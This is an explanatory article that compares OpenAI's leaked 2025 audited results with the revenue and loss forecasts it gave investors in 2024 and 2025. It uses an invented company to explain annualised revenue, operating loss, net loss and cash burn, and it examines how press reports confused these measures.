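# OpenAI's 2025 results compared with its earlier revenue and loss forecasts

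## What is being compared, and on which measures?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot released in November 2022. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and workplaces, and it charges software developers by usage for access to its models. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), also lists advertising and commerce as newer sources of income. The company spends far more than it earns. In 2024 and 2025 it told investors several times how much revenue it expected in 2025 and how much it expected to lose, and in June 2026 its audited accounts for that year leaked. Comparing the forecasts with the accounts shows how well OpenAI could predict its own business, but only where both figures measure the same thing, which they often don't.

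OpenAI is still a private company, so it does not have to publish its accounts as a listed company would. But it does have to persuade investors to pay now for a share of profits that may be years away, and a company that loses money has little to show them except its growth so far and a plan. In the New York Times story *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*, Isaac and Griffith (2024) found signs in OpenAI's fundraising documents that it would have to keep raising money over the following year, because its expenses grew along with its number of users.

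The public knows these forecasts only because journalists obtained documents or spoke to anonymous people who had seen the figures. The results came out in much the same way. The blogger Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the leaked statements, which the Financial Times independently verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on the leak and expected a share listing to bring the final versions within months. That timing seemed reasonable in June, when OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document for a US listing, although it warned in the same statement that "it may be a while" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the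 first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

### The forecast rounds

OpenAI gave investors three sets of forecasts for 2025 and then, once the year was over, an update with its first results.

- Autumn 2024. In September OpenAI circulated financial documents among potential investors, for a round that it hoped would raise about $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. The New York Times reviewed them, and CNBC separately confirmed the annual revenue and loss forecasts, according to Ma (2024), in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*. The round closed at $6.6 billion, as Mathews (2024), in *IT’S OFFICIAL*, reported on 2 October. A week later the technology news outlet The Information published more of the projections, in Weinberg's *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (2024).
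- Early 2025. The Information reported on 21 February that OpenAI had given investors new forecasts "in recent weeks" while raising more cash. Bloomberg followed on 26 March with a revenue forecast from one unnamed person, in a story available as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025). At that point OpenAI was finalising a $40 billion round led by the Japanese group SoftBank, according to Analytics India Magazine, and Fortune (2025) dates its closing to the same month. The Information published further projections in April.
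- Mid-2025. On 5 September The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its forecasts of both revenue and cash burn. In November the Wall Street Journal described documents that OpenAI had shared with investors over the summer, which Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, summarised for Fortune. The reports do not tie these forecasts to a particular funding round. The nearest transaction was a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $500 billion, which The Information mentioned in a follow-up. In a sale of that kind the money goes to the staff who sell.
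- February 2026 update. CNBC was first with the new long-range revenue forecast, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, a Bloomberg story of 20 February that relied on one unnamed person. Reuters had the 2025 results the same day, also from one person, and The Information worked from the financial forecasts themselves. OpenAI was then seeking more than $100 billion from investors. A week later the sum stood at up to $110 billion, as the title of The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) records.

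The evidence for these rounds is uneven. Reporters at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal worked from documents. Bloomberg's March 2025 figure comes from one person, who was discussing internal communications, so investors probably saw the same number, but this is not certain. Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025) noted that The Information's September story cited no source. Still, the accounts are fairly consistent. Citing The Information, the technology site The Decoder dates the cash forecasts in *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* to the first and third quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which matches the dates above.

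### One year, several losses

The harder problem is the word "loss", which can refer to very different amounts for the same company in the same year. Take an invented company, Tern, which sells a translation app by subscription. Its accounts for one year look like this, leaving out interest and tax:

| Line in Tern's accounts | $ million |
|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | −60 |
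| Research, sales and administration | −110 |
| Operating loss | −70 |
| Revaluation of investors' convertible claims | −50 |
| Net loss | −120 |
| Part of the loss assigned to other holders | +30 |
| Net loss attributable to Tern | −90 |

Recognised revenue is sales counted in the period when the company delivers the service. Tern's customers paid $110 million during the year, but $10 million of that was for subscription months in the following year, so Tern will count it as revenue then.

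Annualised revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It reflects the current pace of sales, so it can't be used to check a forecast of a year's sales. Tern grew all year and had revenue of $12 million in December, so it can advertise annualised revenue of $144 million, although it has never sold that much in a year. The gap between annualised revenue and a year's actual revenue is large for a fast-growing company. Friar gives OpenAI's "ARR", the company's label for annualised revenue, as $6 billion for 2024, while Bloomberg's source put revenue for the whole year at $3.7 billion.

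Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering the product to users. For Tern, as for OpenAI, this is mostly inference, the computing that runs the finished model each time a customer uses it. Training a new model counts as research. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, so Tern's is 40 per cent. Companies sometimes quote an "adjusted" gross margin, which they define themselves. The Decoder gives OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2024 as 40 per cent, but the revenue and cost of revenue in the leaked statements give about 28 per cent.

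Operating loss is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before interest, revaluations and tax. Those costs include stock-based compensation, meaning pay in shares, which made up $40 million of the $110 million that Tern spent on research, sales and administration. It is a real cost to the existing owners, who end up with a smaller part of the company, and the accounts treat it as one, but Tern spends no cash when it grants the shares. Tern could therefore truthfully tell investors that it lost $30 million "before stock-based compensation", and a reader who missed the last three words would underestimate its operating loss by $40 million.

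Isaac and Griffith report that OpenAI's autumn 2024 documents left equity pay out of the expected 2024 loss of about $5 billion and did not fully explain several other large expenses. The Information's October 2024 analysis also excluded equity pay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*.

Net loss is the loss after everything, including changes in value that involve no cash. Some years ago Tern raised money by selling claims that investors can convert into shares. These claims have gained value as Tern has, and the accounting rules for them require Tern to record the increase as a loss, here $50 million. Outside investors own a quarter of the subsidiary through which Tern does all its business, so the accounts assign them a quarter of the net loss. The remaining $90 million is the net loss attributable to Tern. Zitron's account of OpenAI's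 leaked statements has the same kinds of line items in the same order, with far larger sums.

Cash burn, which is not in the table, is the cash that the business used up in the period, before counting money raised from investors. Tern's cash burn was $15 million. This is its $70 million operating loss, less $40 million of pay in shares, $10 million for computing that it used in December but had not yet paid for, and $10 million for subscriptions that customers paid in advance, plus $5 million for servers that it bought in the last week of December. Tern has already paid for the servers, but the accounts will spread their cost over the years in which they run.

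70 − 40 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 15

So Tern burned $15 million of cash, had an operating loss of $70 million and had a net loss of $120 million in the same year, and all three figures are accurate. Cash burn isn't always the smallest. If Tern had bought $100 million of servers instead of $5 million, it would have burned $110 million, well above its operating loss. Cash burn helps an investor judge how soon the company will need more money, while the operating loss is a better guide to whether the business covers its costs, including those it has put off or paid in shares.

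Press reports confuse these measures fairly often, including in their coverage of OpenAI. The Information's September 2025 story reported a projected cash burn of $115 billion through 2029. Wong (2025), in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, called the same sum "spending", which would normally mean everything the company pays out, without subtracting what customers pay in. Smith gives a figure for OpenAI's expected 2025 "net loss" that The Decoder lists as cash burn. The Decoder puts cash burn for 2024 at roughly $2 billion, while a summary in Ground News' *OpenAI plans to shift compute needs from Microsoft to SoftBank* (2025) gives $5 billion, which appears to be the expected loss mislabeled as cash burn.

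### Scoring a forecast

The size of a miss is easiest to compare as a percentage of the forecast:

forecast error = (actual − forecast) ÷ forecast × 100 per cent

If Tern had forecast revenue of $80 million and then recognised $100 million, its forecast error would be +25 per cent. A positive error means the actual figure was higher than forecast, which is good for revenue but bad for losses and cash burn when they are entered as positive amounts. Gross margin is already a percentage, so its error is clearer as a difference in percentage points.

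A loss is the difference between two larger numbers, so a modest percentage error in either can produce a much larger one in the loss. Suppose Tern had correctly forecast revenue of $100 million but had expected total costs of $150 million, and they came to $170 million. Under the formula, its error would be 13 per cent for costs and 40 per cent for the operating loss. A large error in a forecast loss is therefore weaker evidence of bad planning than the same error in forecast revenue.

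A fair test also compares a forecast with a result on the same measure. Suppose Tern told investors to expect a cash burn of $20 million and burned $15 million. The error is −25 per cent, and Tern did better than forecast. Someone who compared the same forecast with the operating loss in Tern's accounts would get an error of +250 per cent, and might conclude that Tern had lost control of its spending or misled its investors. This mistake is easy to make with OpenAI, because the leaked statements feature the operating loss and net loss prominently, while many of the forecasts reported in the press were of cash burn. Where no figure on the same measure exists, an analyst should say so, or make an adjustment and show it.

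Revenue is safer to compare than losses. In an April 2026 Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2026), Friar said that OpenAI already measured its revenue the way a listed company must report it. This makes a serious mismatch with the autumn 2024 forecasts less likely, though it does not prove that they followed the same rules.

A forecast's accuracy also depends on how much of the year had passed when the company made it. Suppose that in early September Tern predicts $104 million of revenue for the year and ends up with $100 million, an error of a little under 4 per cent. Tern already knew that it had recognised $56 million by the end of August, so it was predicting only the last four months. It expected $48 million for those months and got $44 million, an error of over 8 per cent. Much of a late forecast is results the company already knows, so it should be more accurate than an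 early one even if the forecaster has no more skill.

By this standard the autumn 2024 forecast is the hardest test for OpenAI, since the company made it about three months before 2025 began. The Information reported the early 2025 forecast less than two months into the year, and Bloomberg reported its revenue figure nearly three months in. The mid-2025 forecast is harder to date. It reached the press eight months into the year, but Wong notes that The Information gave no details of how or when OpenAI had informed its shareholders, and the Wall Street Journal's documents are dated only to "this summer". A publication date gives only the latest possible date for a forecast, which the company may have made weeks or months earlier. The February 2026 update came after the year had ended, so its figures for 2025 are early results, and only its figures for later years are forecasts.

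## What do the leaked statements say about 2025, and are they reliable?

Someone leaked OpenAI's audited statements to Ed Zitron, a blogger and public relations consultant whose newsletter argues that generative AI is a financial bubble. He published figures from them on 15 June 2026. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, a newsletter article critical of Zitron, reports that he shared the data with the Financial Times to check that it was genuine. The newspaper then ran its own story, citing figures that people familiar with the matter had confirmed, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

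Zitron did not publish the statements. His article lists the income statement for each year, the steps from the operating loss to the net loss, a few balance sheet totals and OpenAI's dealings with SoftBank and Microsoft. It has no cash flow statement, no auditor's report and none of the notes in which a company explains how it treated unusual items. The missing notes are a handicap because the largest item in the 2025 accounts is very unusual. Zitron called the documents detailed and said he needed time to work through them.

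The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to comment on the leaked figures, and the company has not confirmed them since. The S-1 it submitted in June is confidential, so the regulator can read it but the public can't until the company moves ahead with its listing, now planned for 2027. On 4 December, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the full details of OpenAI's results were not public. Nearly six months after the leak, Zitron's figures still can't be checked against official ones.

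There are still good reasons to trust the leaked statements. The lines add up to the totals, apart from small rounding differences. Revenue for 2024 matches the $3.7 billion that Bloomberg's source gave in March 2025. The 2025 revenue figure contradicts Zitron's own argument, which he had made for months, that OpenAI sold far less than the press believed. He is therefore unlikely to have altered the numbers to make the company look worse.

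The press coverage adds less support for the figures than it seems to, because it all goes back to one set of documents and the Financial Times's anonymous confirmations. The blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* names Reuters, The Next Web and Benzinga among the outlets that repeated the figures and credited only the Financial Times, which had received them from Zitron. The confirmations also look firmer for some figures than for others. The Energy Mag's summary of the Financial Times story includes rounded figures for revenue, total spending, the two largest operating expenses and the net loss attributable to OpenAI. It doesn't include the sums that passed between OpenAI and its investors, which rest mainly on Zitron's reading of the documents.

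### Revenue, costs and the operating loss

The table shows the income statement as Zitron reported it, down to the operating loss, in billions of dollars. The last column is the 2025 figure divided by the 2024 figure.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
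| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 2.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |

Research and development made up 56 per cent of all costs in 2025 and exceeded revenue by about $6 billion, so OpenAI would have had an operating loss even if delivering and selling its products had cost nothing. Spending on sales and marketing was much smaller but grew fastest, to more than five times its 2024 level.

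Two of the commentaries describe the trend in opposite ways. OpenAI's costs rose by $21.5 billion in 2025 and its revenue by $9.4 billion, but revenue grew faster in percentage terms. The Energy Mag states that costs rose faster than revenue, which is true only in dollars. The operating loss more than doubled, but it fell from $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* describes the loss as shrinking, which is true only relative to sales.

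### Dealings with SoftBank and Microsoft

SoftBank and Microsoft own part of OpenAI, which makes them related parties in accounting terms. Companies have to disclose their dealings with related parties because the prices may differ from those that unrelated companies would agree on. According to Zitron, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million.

Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* counts both sums as revenue and concludes that about 9 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from these two investors. Zitron wrote only that they paid the money, so 9 per cent is best read as an upper limit. Even without any of the $1.17 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have been $11.9 billion, more than three times the 2024 total, so these sales do not explain its growth.

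Far more money was due in the other direction. Microsoft's charges to OpenAI came to $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs:

- $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models
- $6.05 billion in cost of revenue
- $527 million for sales and marketing
- $42 million for general and administrative expenses.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft's charges made up about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55 per cent of its research and development spending. OpenAI's operating loss is therefore sensitive to what Microsoft, a shareholder, charges for computing. If Microsoft's prices had been 10 per cent higher and OpenAI had bought the same amount, the operating loss would have been about $1.7 billion larger.

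The $17.2 billion is an expense that OpenAI recorded, though several articles describe it as money the company paid. At the end of the year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, along with some much smaller sums.

### From the operating loss to the net loss

Zitron's headline, that losses grew nearly eightfold, refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which went from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold. These are the steps between the two measures in 2025:

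| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −20.92 |
| Revaluation of convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items, net | +2.12 |
| Net loss | −60.35 |
| Part assigned to noncontrolling members' capital | +17.87 |
| Part assigned to redeemable noncontrolling interests | +3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | −38.53 |

The $2.12 billion is the amount needed to get from the first two lines to the net loss. Zitron does not give this figure, and he mentions interest income, interest expense and other minor factors without amounts.

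The revaluation is almost twice as large as the operating loss. It arose because investors held convertible interest rights instead of ordinary shares until OpenAI restructured in late 2025. US accounting rules treated these rights as liabilities, as the Financial Times explained, and OpenAI had to revalue them periodically as the company became more valuable.

A convertible right of this kind is closer to a promise to hand over something valuable later than to an ordinary share, so the company owes more as its value rises. If the price of an ordinary share doubles, the company owes nothing more and records no loss. The $50 million revaluation in the accounts of Tern, the invented translation company, could have arisen from such a right. Its investors' claims convert into a tenth of its shares. Tern was worth $1 billion at the start of the year, so the claims were a liability of $100 million.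 By the end of the year it was worth $1.5 billion, and it had to raise the liability to $150 million.

Tern's other owners are worse off than if they had kept that tenth of the business for themselves, but the loss doesn't measure the cost of running the app. Perversely, the more highly investors value the company, the more it appears to lose. OpenAI had sought a valuation of $150 billion in autumn 2024, and its employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation the following year, so a very large charge is unsurprising. The $41.55 billion also covers warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price and become more valuable as the company's valuation rises.

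According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's old structure and a rising valuation together produced the charge, and the conversion to a for-profit company was supposed to end it. Zitron wrongly wrote that the conversion led to the loss, and *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) repeated the error.

### $41.55 billion or $30 billion?

The Financial Times's source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, compared with $41.55 billion in Zitron's account. None of the reporting explains the difference.

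The lower figure may cover only the convertible interests, while the higher one includes the warrants. Or the source may have meant OpenAI's share of the charge, after the accounts had assigned some of it to other holders. Those holders took 36 per cent of the net loss. If they also took 36 per cent of the revaluation, OpenAI's share would be about $26.5 billion, which is fairly close to $30 billion, but the published figures don't show that the accounts divided the charge this way. The source may also have been imprecise.

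For now, $41.55 billion is the better figure for the charge, because it comes from the leaked statements and fits their other lines. A $30 billion charge would leave $9.4 billion of the $60.35 billion net loss unexplained.

The same source said that OpenAI did not expect the charge to recur after the restructuring, but OpenAI recorded a very similar one in the first quarter of 2026. It had an operating loss of $9.3 billion that quarter and a net loss of over $21.3 billion, including $12.4 billion from revaluing investor rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It is unclear which rights OpenAI still had to revalue by then, but the new charge is a reason for some caution about the source's other statements, including that OpenAI lost about $8 billion in 2025 before several non-cash items.

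### Who bears the rest of the loss?

The last two steps in the table take $21.82 billion off the loss by assigning that part of it to other owners, as with Tern's partly owned subsidiary. Accountants call these owners' stakes noncontrolling interests, and they are "redeemable" if the holders can, in some circumstances, require the company to buy them back. All the costs are still in the accounts, although Zitron described this as removing costs and said of the equivalent step in 2024 that it was unclear what it meant.

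The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when the accounts assigned $3.74 billion of an $8.84 billion net loss to other holders. These holders were probably part-owners of a limited liability company within the OpenAI group, since "members" is the legal term for the owners of such a company. Cape Fear Advisors could establish the effect of the assignments but not their meaning, which the notes to the accounts would presumably explain.

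The operating loss is more useful than the other figures for judging forecasts because OpenAI could plan how much to spend on computing and staff. The revaluation depended on what investors would pay for the company, and the division among owners depended on its legal structure.

### Zitron's earlier case against the revenue figures

Before the leak, the most detailed challenge to OpenAI's reported revenue came from Zitron himself. In November 2025 he obtained a different set of documents, about OpenAI's dealings with Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI had agreed to give Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, and the documents showed how much Microsoft had received. Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, divided those amounts by 0.2 to estimate OpenAI's revenue. For 2024, in millions of dollars:

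493.8 ÷ 0.2 = 2,469

He did the same for 2025, with these results in billions of dollars:

| Period | Microsoft's receipts | Implied revenue | Revenue from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.494 | at least 2.47 | 3.7 |
| January to June 2025 | 0.455 | at least 2.27 | 4.3 |
| January to September 2025 | 0.866 | at least 4.33 | none given |

*OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg in The Information, reported revenue of $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, based on OpenAI's financial disclosures to shareholders. Zitron's method gave barely half of that. He later added that the Azure figures followed accrual accounting, which assigns revenue to the quarter in which it arose. This rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that Microsoft received its share months late. Zitron could not see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion for the year.

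At this stage Zitron was fairly careful, writing "at least" before nearly every estimate and listing money that the documents might leave out. By April 2026 he had dropped this caution and was treating what had been a minimum as the estimate itself. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* quotes him as citing "a mere $2.27 billion" for the first half of 2025. He also called the $13 billion very unlikely, because OpenAI would have needed to make $8 billion in a single quarter. He suggested that the company was misleading its investors, though he admitted that he could not be certain.

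The audited revenue of $13.07 billion shows that this was wrong. Zitron's arithmetic about the last quarter was sound, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. The much more sensible conclusion is that the $4.33 billion figure for revenue through September was too low. If it were right, OpenAI would have needed $8.74 billion in the last three months of the year, more than four times what his method gave for the previous three. Revenue would then have had to fall by about a third immediately, to the $5.7 billion OpenAI had in the first quarter of 2026.

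The higher figures fit together well. OpenAI announced annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, or about $0.83 billion a month, and its monthly revenue had reached about $2 billion by the end of the year, according to The Energy Mag. If monthly revenue had risen in a straight line, second-half revenue would have been about $9.1 billion. Subtracting the reported first-half revenue from the audited total leaves $8.8 billion. This check is rough, partly because the June figure left out licensing income and large one-off deals, but Zitron's lower estimates would be far too low to match.

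The usual explanation for why his method went wrong is that Microsoft and OpenAI were each paying the other. Microsoft paid OpenAI roughly 20 per cent of what it earned from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reported that the documents in the Azure leak showed Microsoft's share after subtracting these payments. Dividing that net amount by 0.2 therefore gives too low a figure for OpenAI's revenue.

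Microsoft's payments to OpenAI probably explain part of the gap, but the audited statements make it unlikely that they explain all of it. Twenty per cent of $4.3 billion is $860 million, which is $405 million more than Microsoft's recorded receipts for the first half of 2025. To account for the whole gap, Microsoft would have had to pay OpenAI $405 million in those six months, but Zitron's figures from the audited statements show only $303 million from Microsoft for the entire year. The accounts may record some of these payments elsewhere, or some of OpenAI's revenue may have fallen outside the sharing agreement.

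The cost figures have a similar mismatch. According to the Azure documents, OpenAI had spent $8.67 billion on inference by September 2025, more than its audited cost of revenue for the whole year. Microsoft's records and OpenAI's accounts may well classify the same transactions differently. If so, both sets of figures could be correct, but readers can't reliably calculate one from the other.

Zitron also made a much better estimate at around the same time. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, he used other outlets' reporting to put revenue at around $8 billion by the end of September. That would leave about $5.1 billion of the audited total for the last quarter, or $1.7 billion a month, which is quite consistent with $2 billion a month at the end of the year. He also questioned there a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 2025 revenue was "well more" than $13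 billion. If Altman meant recognised revenue for the calendar year, Zitron was right to doubt it, because the audited figure is less than 1 per cent above $13 billion.

When Zitron published the audited revenue in June, he did not mention his earlier estimates. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* pointed this out the next day and left open whether he would acknowledge the error later. He does not appear to have responded about revenue. The closest thing to a reply is Obsolete's report that he now seems to think training costs should be included when calculating gross margin.

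## How close were the revenue forecasts?

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was higher than it predicted in any of its three forecast rounds, but the gap narrowed with each round. The errors in this table are relative to the $13.07 billion of revenue in the leaked statements.

| Forecast round | Forecast of 2025 revenue, $ billion | Forecast error, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.6 | +13 |
| Early 2025 | 12.7 | +3 |
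| Mid-2025 | 13.0 | +0.5 |

In August 2024, shortly before the first of these forecasts reached the press, OpenAI's revenue was about $300 million a month, according to Isaac and Griffith. To reach the forecast $11.6 billion in 2025, it would have to average $967 million a month. OpenAI correctly estimated its 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion but underestimated its growth in 2025. The forecast implied that 2025 revenue would be 3.1 times the 2024 total, but it was 3.5 times. The company expected to add $7.9 billion and added $9.4 billion, 19 per cent more.

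An error of 13 per cent is fairly small for a company growing this fast, but simply assuming that 2024's growth rate would continue would have given a more accurate forecast. OpenAI had revenue of roughly $1 billion in 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, so it was on course to grow about 3.7-fold in 2024. The same growth in 2025 would have brought revenue to $13.7 billion, about 5 per cent more than the actual figure. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, and OpenAI was right to expect this, but it expected too large a fall. The comparison is rough because the 2023 figure is rounded.

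Friar was more guarded in public. On 20 February 2025 she told CNBC that revenue of $11 billion was within "the realm of possibility", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Says Company’s Revenue Could Reach $11 Billion*. The audited figure is 19 per cent higher, but counting her remark as a forecast would be unfair, since she said only that the company could reach that sum. She probably knew of a higher number, because OpenAI had already given investors its new forecasts.

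Those early 2025 forecasts are the best evidence that OpenAI could predict its revenue. Other reporting supports Bloomberg's single-source figure of $12.7 billion. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion*, a Reuters story from June 2025, describes $12.7 billion as a target OpenAI had shared with investors. The documents that The Information saw also forecast about $13 billion for 2025, and their totals for later years match, after rounding, those Quartz quotes from Bloomberg. If these were the forecasts that The Information reported in February, OpenAI had little more than a month of 2025 results when it made them. Annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion in December 2024, so the company was predicting that its 2025 revenue would be more than double that, and its forecast was off by only 3 per cent.

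The mid-2025 forecast was almost exactly right, but it is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's ability to forecast. The documents from that summer expected $13 billion in sales, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had already recognised $4.3 billion by the end of June, so it needed another $8.7 billion, and it got about $8.8 billion. June's pace would have produced only about $5 billion in the second half, so the forecast depended on further growth. But many of OpenAI's customers pay by the month, so the company could watch that growth almost as it happened. It was still calling $13 billion its target in September, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Reportedly Rakes In Revenue Of Over $4B In H1*, when only about $5 billion of the year's revenue was still to come. A company that can predict its sales one or two quarters ahead may still be unable to predict them three years ahead, which is what its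 investors most need to know.

The 0.5 per cent figure is also too precise, because most reports give the forecast only as $13 billion. If the exact forecast was $12.8 billion, OpenAI beat it by 2 per cent, and if it was $13.2 billion, OpenAI fell short by 1 per cent.

All three errors in the table are positive, but the forecasts are all for the same year, so a single surprise, such as a surge in subscriptions, could have made all of them too low. The errors therefore don't show whether OpenAI forecast low on purpose.

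### Did OpenAI beat a target of $10 billion?

When the 2025 results came out in February 2026, reports differed on the target. CNBC's sources said that revenue had beaten a target of $10 billion. The Information's documents, as summarised by The Decoder, showed revenue of $13.1 billion, $100 million above forecast, which implies a forecast of $13.0 billion. If the forecast was instead $10 billion, revenue exceeded it by 31 per cent, which would suggest that OpenAI was either very cautious or poor at predicting its sales.

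The $10 billion target reappeared in June. The Next Web called it OpenAI's own internal target in an article about the Financial Times's figures, without making clear whether the Financial Times had reported it. Quartz (2026) then repeated it, citing The Next Web. This repetition adds nothing to the evidence, and no outlet has explained where the target came from. There are several possibilities:

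- An older plan. It would have to date from before September 2024, because by then OpenAI was already showing investors $11.6 billion. A target that old would be an odd one to measure the 2025 results against.
- A narrower definition of revenue. When OpenAI announced annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, it left out licensing income from Microsoft and large one-off deals, according to the CNBC report quoted by Willison (2025), in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. A target with the same exclusions would be lower than $13 billion, but probably not by $3 billion, since Microsoft and SoftBank together paid OpenAI only $1.17 billion that year.
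- A target for existing products. The early 2025 forecast had about $8 billion from ChatGPT subscriptions, $2 billion from developers and $3 billion from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Without the agents, this makes exactly $10 billion. The match is suggestive, but the amounts are rounded and no report describes the target this way.
- A mix-up with the June milestone. A source or reporter may have remembered the $10 billion in annualised revenue as a target for the year.
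- An internal floor. Companies often set a cautious target for their own budgeting and show investors a more ambitious one. This would fit The Next Web's word "internal" and Friar's guarded remark about $11 billion.

An internal floor seems the most likely of these, but only slightly. The evidence is much clearer that OpenAI did not tell investors to expect $10 billion. Every known investor forecast from autumn 2024 onwards was at least $11.6 billion, and the $13 billion forecast appears both in the summer documents and in The Information's report on the first half of the year. The $100 million margin is therefore the right one for judging the mid-2025 forecast, and the $10 billion target is irrelevant to judging any of the forecasts.

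### Did OpenAI miss its target by 35 per cent?

There is also an opposite claim, that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about 35 per cent below target. For this to be true, the target would have to have been about $20 billion, and no known forecast of 2025 revenue was anywhere near that. But $20 billion was roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of the year, and comparing recognised revenue with that figure gives the claimed error:

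(13.07 − 20) ÷ 20 × 100 = −35 per cent

The claim almost certainly comes from confusing annualised revenue with revenue for the year. Late in 2025, Reuters' sources expected annualised revenue of about $20 billion by the end of the year, according to ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports*. A reader could easily mistake that for a forecast of the year's sales. In January 2026 Friar wrote that the company had passed this level and labelled the figure "ARR". Jones's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* correctly kept the label, but other journalists dropped it. Knobloch's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* gave more than $20 billion as OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025, and ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* stated that the company "made $20bn in 2025". The audited figure that leaked in June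 would have looked like an enormous shortfall to anyone who had believed these reports in January.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, the correct measure for this comparison, was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to RTÉ. That was about 7 per cent more than the $20 billion that Reuters' sources had predicted.

The $21.4 billion also fits the audited revenue, since the midpoint between it and the $5.5 billion of December 2024 is $13.45 billion.

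TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of 2025. This seems inconsistent with annualised revenue of $21.4 billion, since twelve times $2 billion is $24 billion. The difference probably arises because OpenAI annualises by multiplying the last four weeks' revenue by 12, which covers only 48 weeks. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end* describes this method. Annualised revenue of $21.4 billion then means $1.78 billion in four weeks, or about $1.97 billion in a 31-day month.

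Altman's remark that Zitron questioned probably involved the same two measures. In a podcast released on 31 October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with reported revenue of $13 billion a year could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). If annualised revenue rose steadily between June and December, it was about $18 billion when the podcast came out. Altman was right if he meant the current pace, as his use of the present tense suggests. But Gerstner's $13 billion was the forecast for the calendar year, so a listener would reasonably have expected a much better result than the one in the accounts.

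Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the same podcast that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen. His claim is consistent with the publicly known forecasts of 2025 revenue, but two months of the year remained, and he was not a neutral source because Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI.

### Was OpenAI right about what it would sell?

OpenAI's forecast of total revenue for 2025 was probably close partly by luck, because some products sold much better than expected and others much worse. However, the public figures on individual products are incomplete.

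When OpenAI made its autumn 2024 forecast, most of its revenue came from ChatGPT. Isaac and Griffith put that year's revenue at $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using the technology, and Friar said in October that consumer subscriptions made up about 75 per cent of revenue. In the long-range forecast, revenue from "other products" also grew to nearly $25 billion by 2029. Siegler pointed out in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* that these products did not exist yet.

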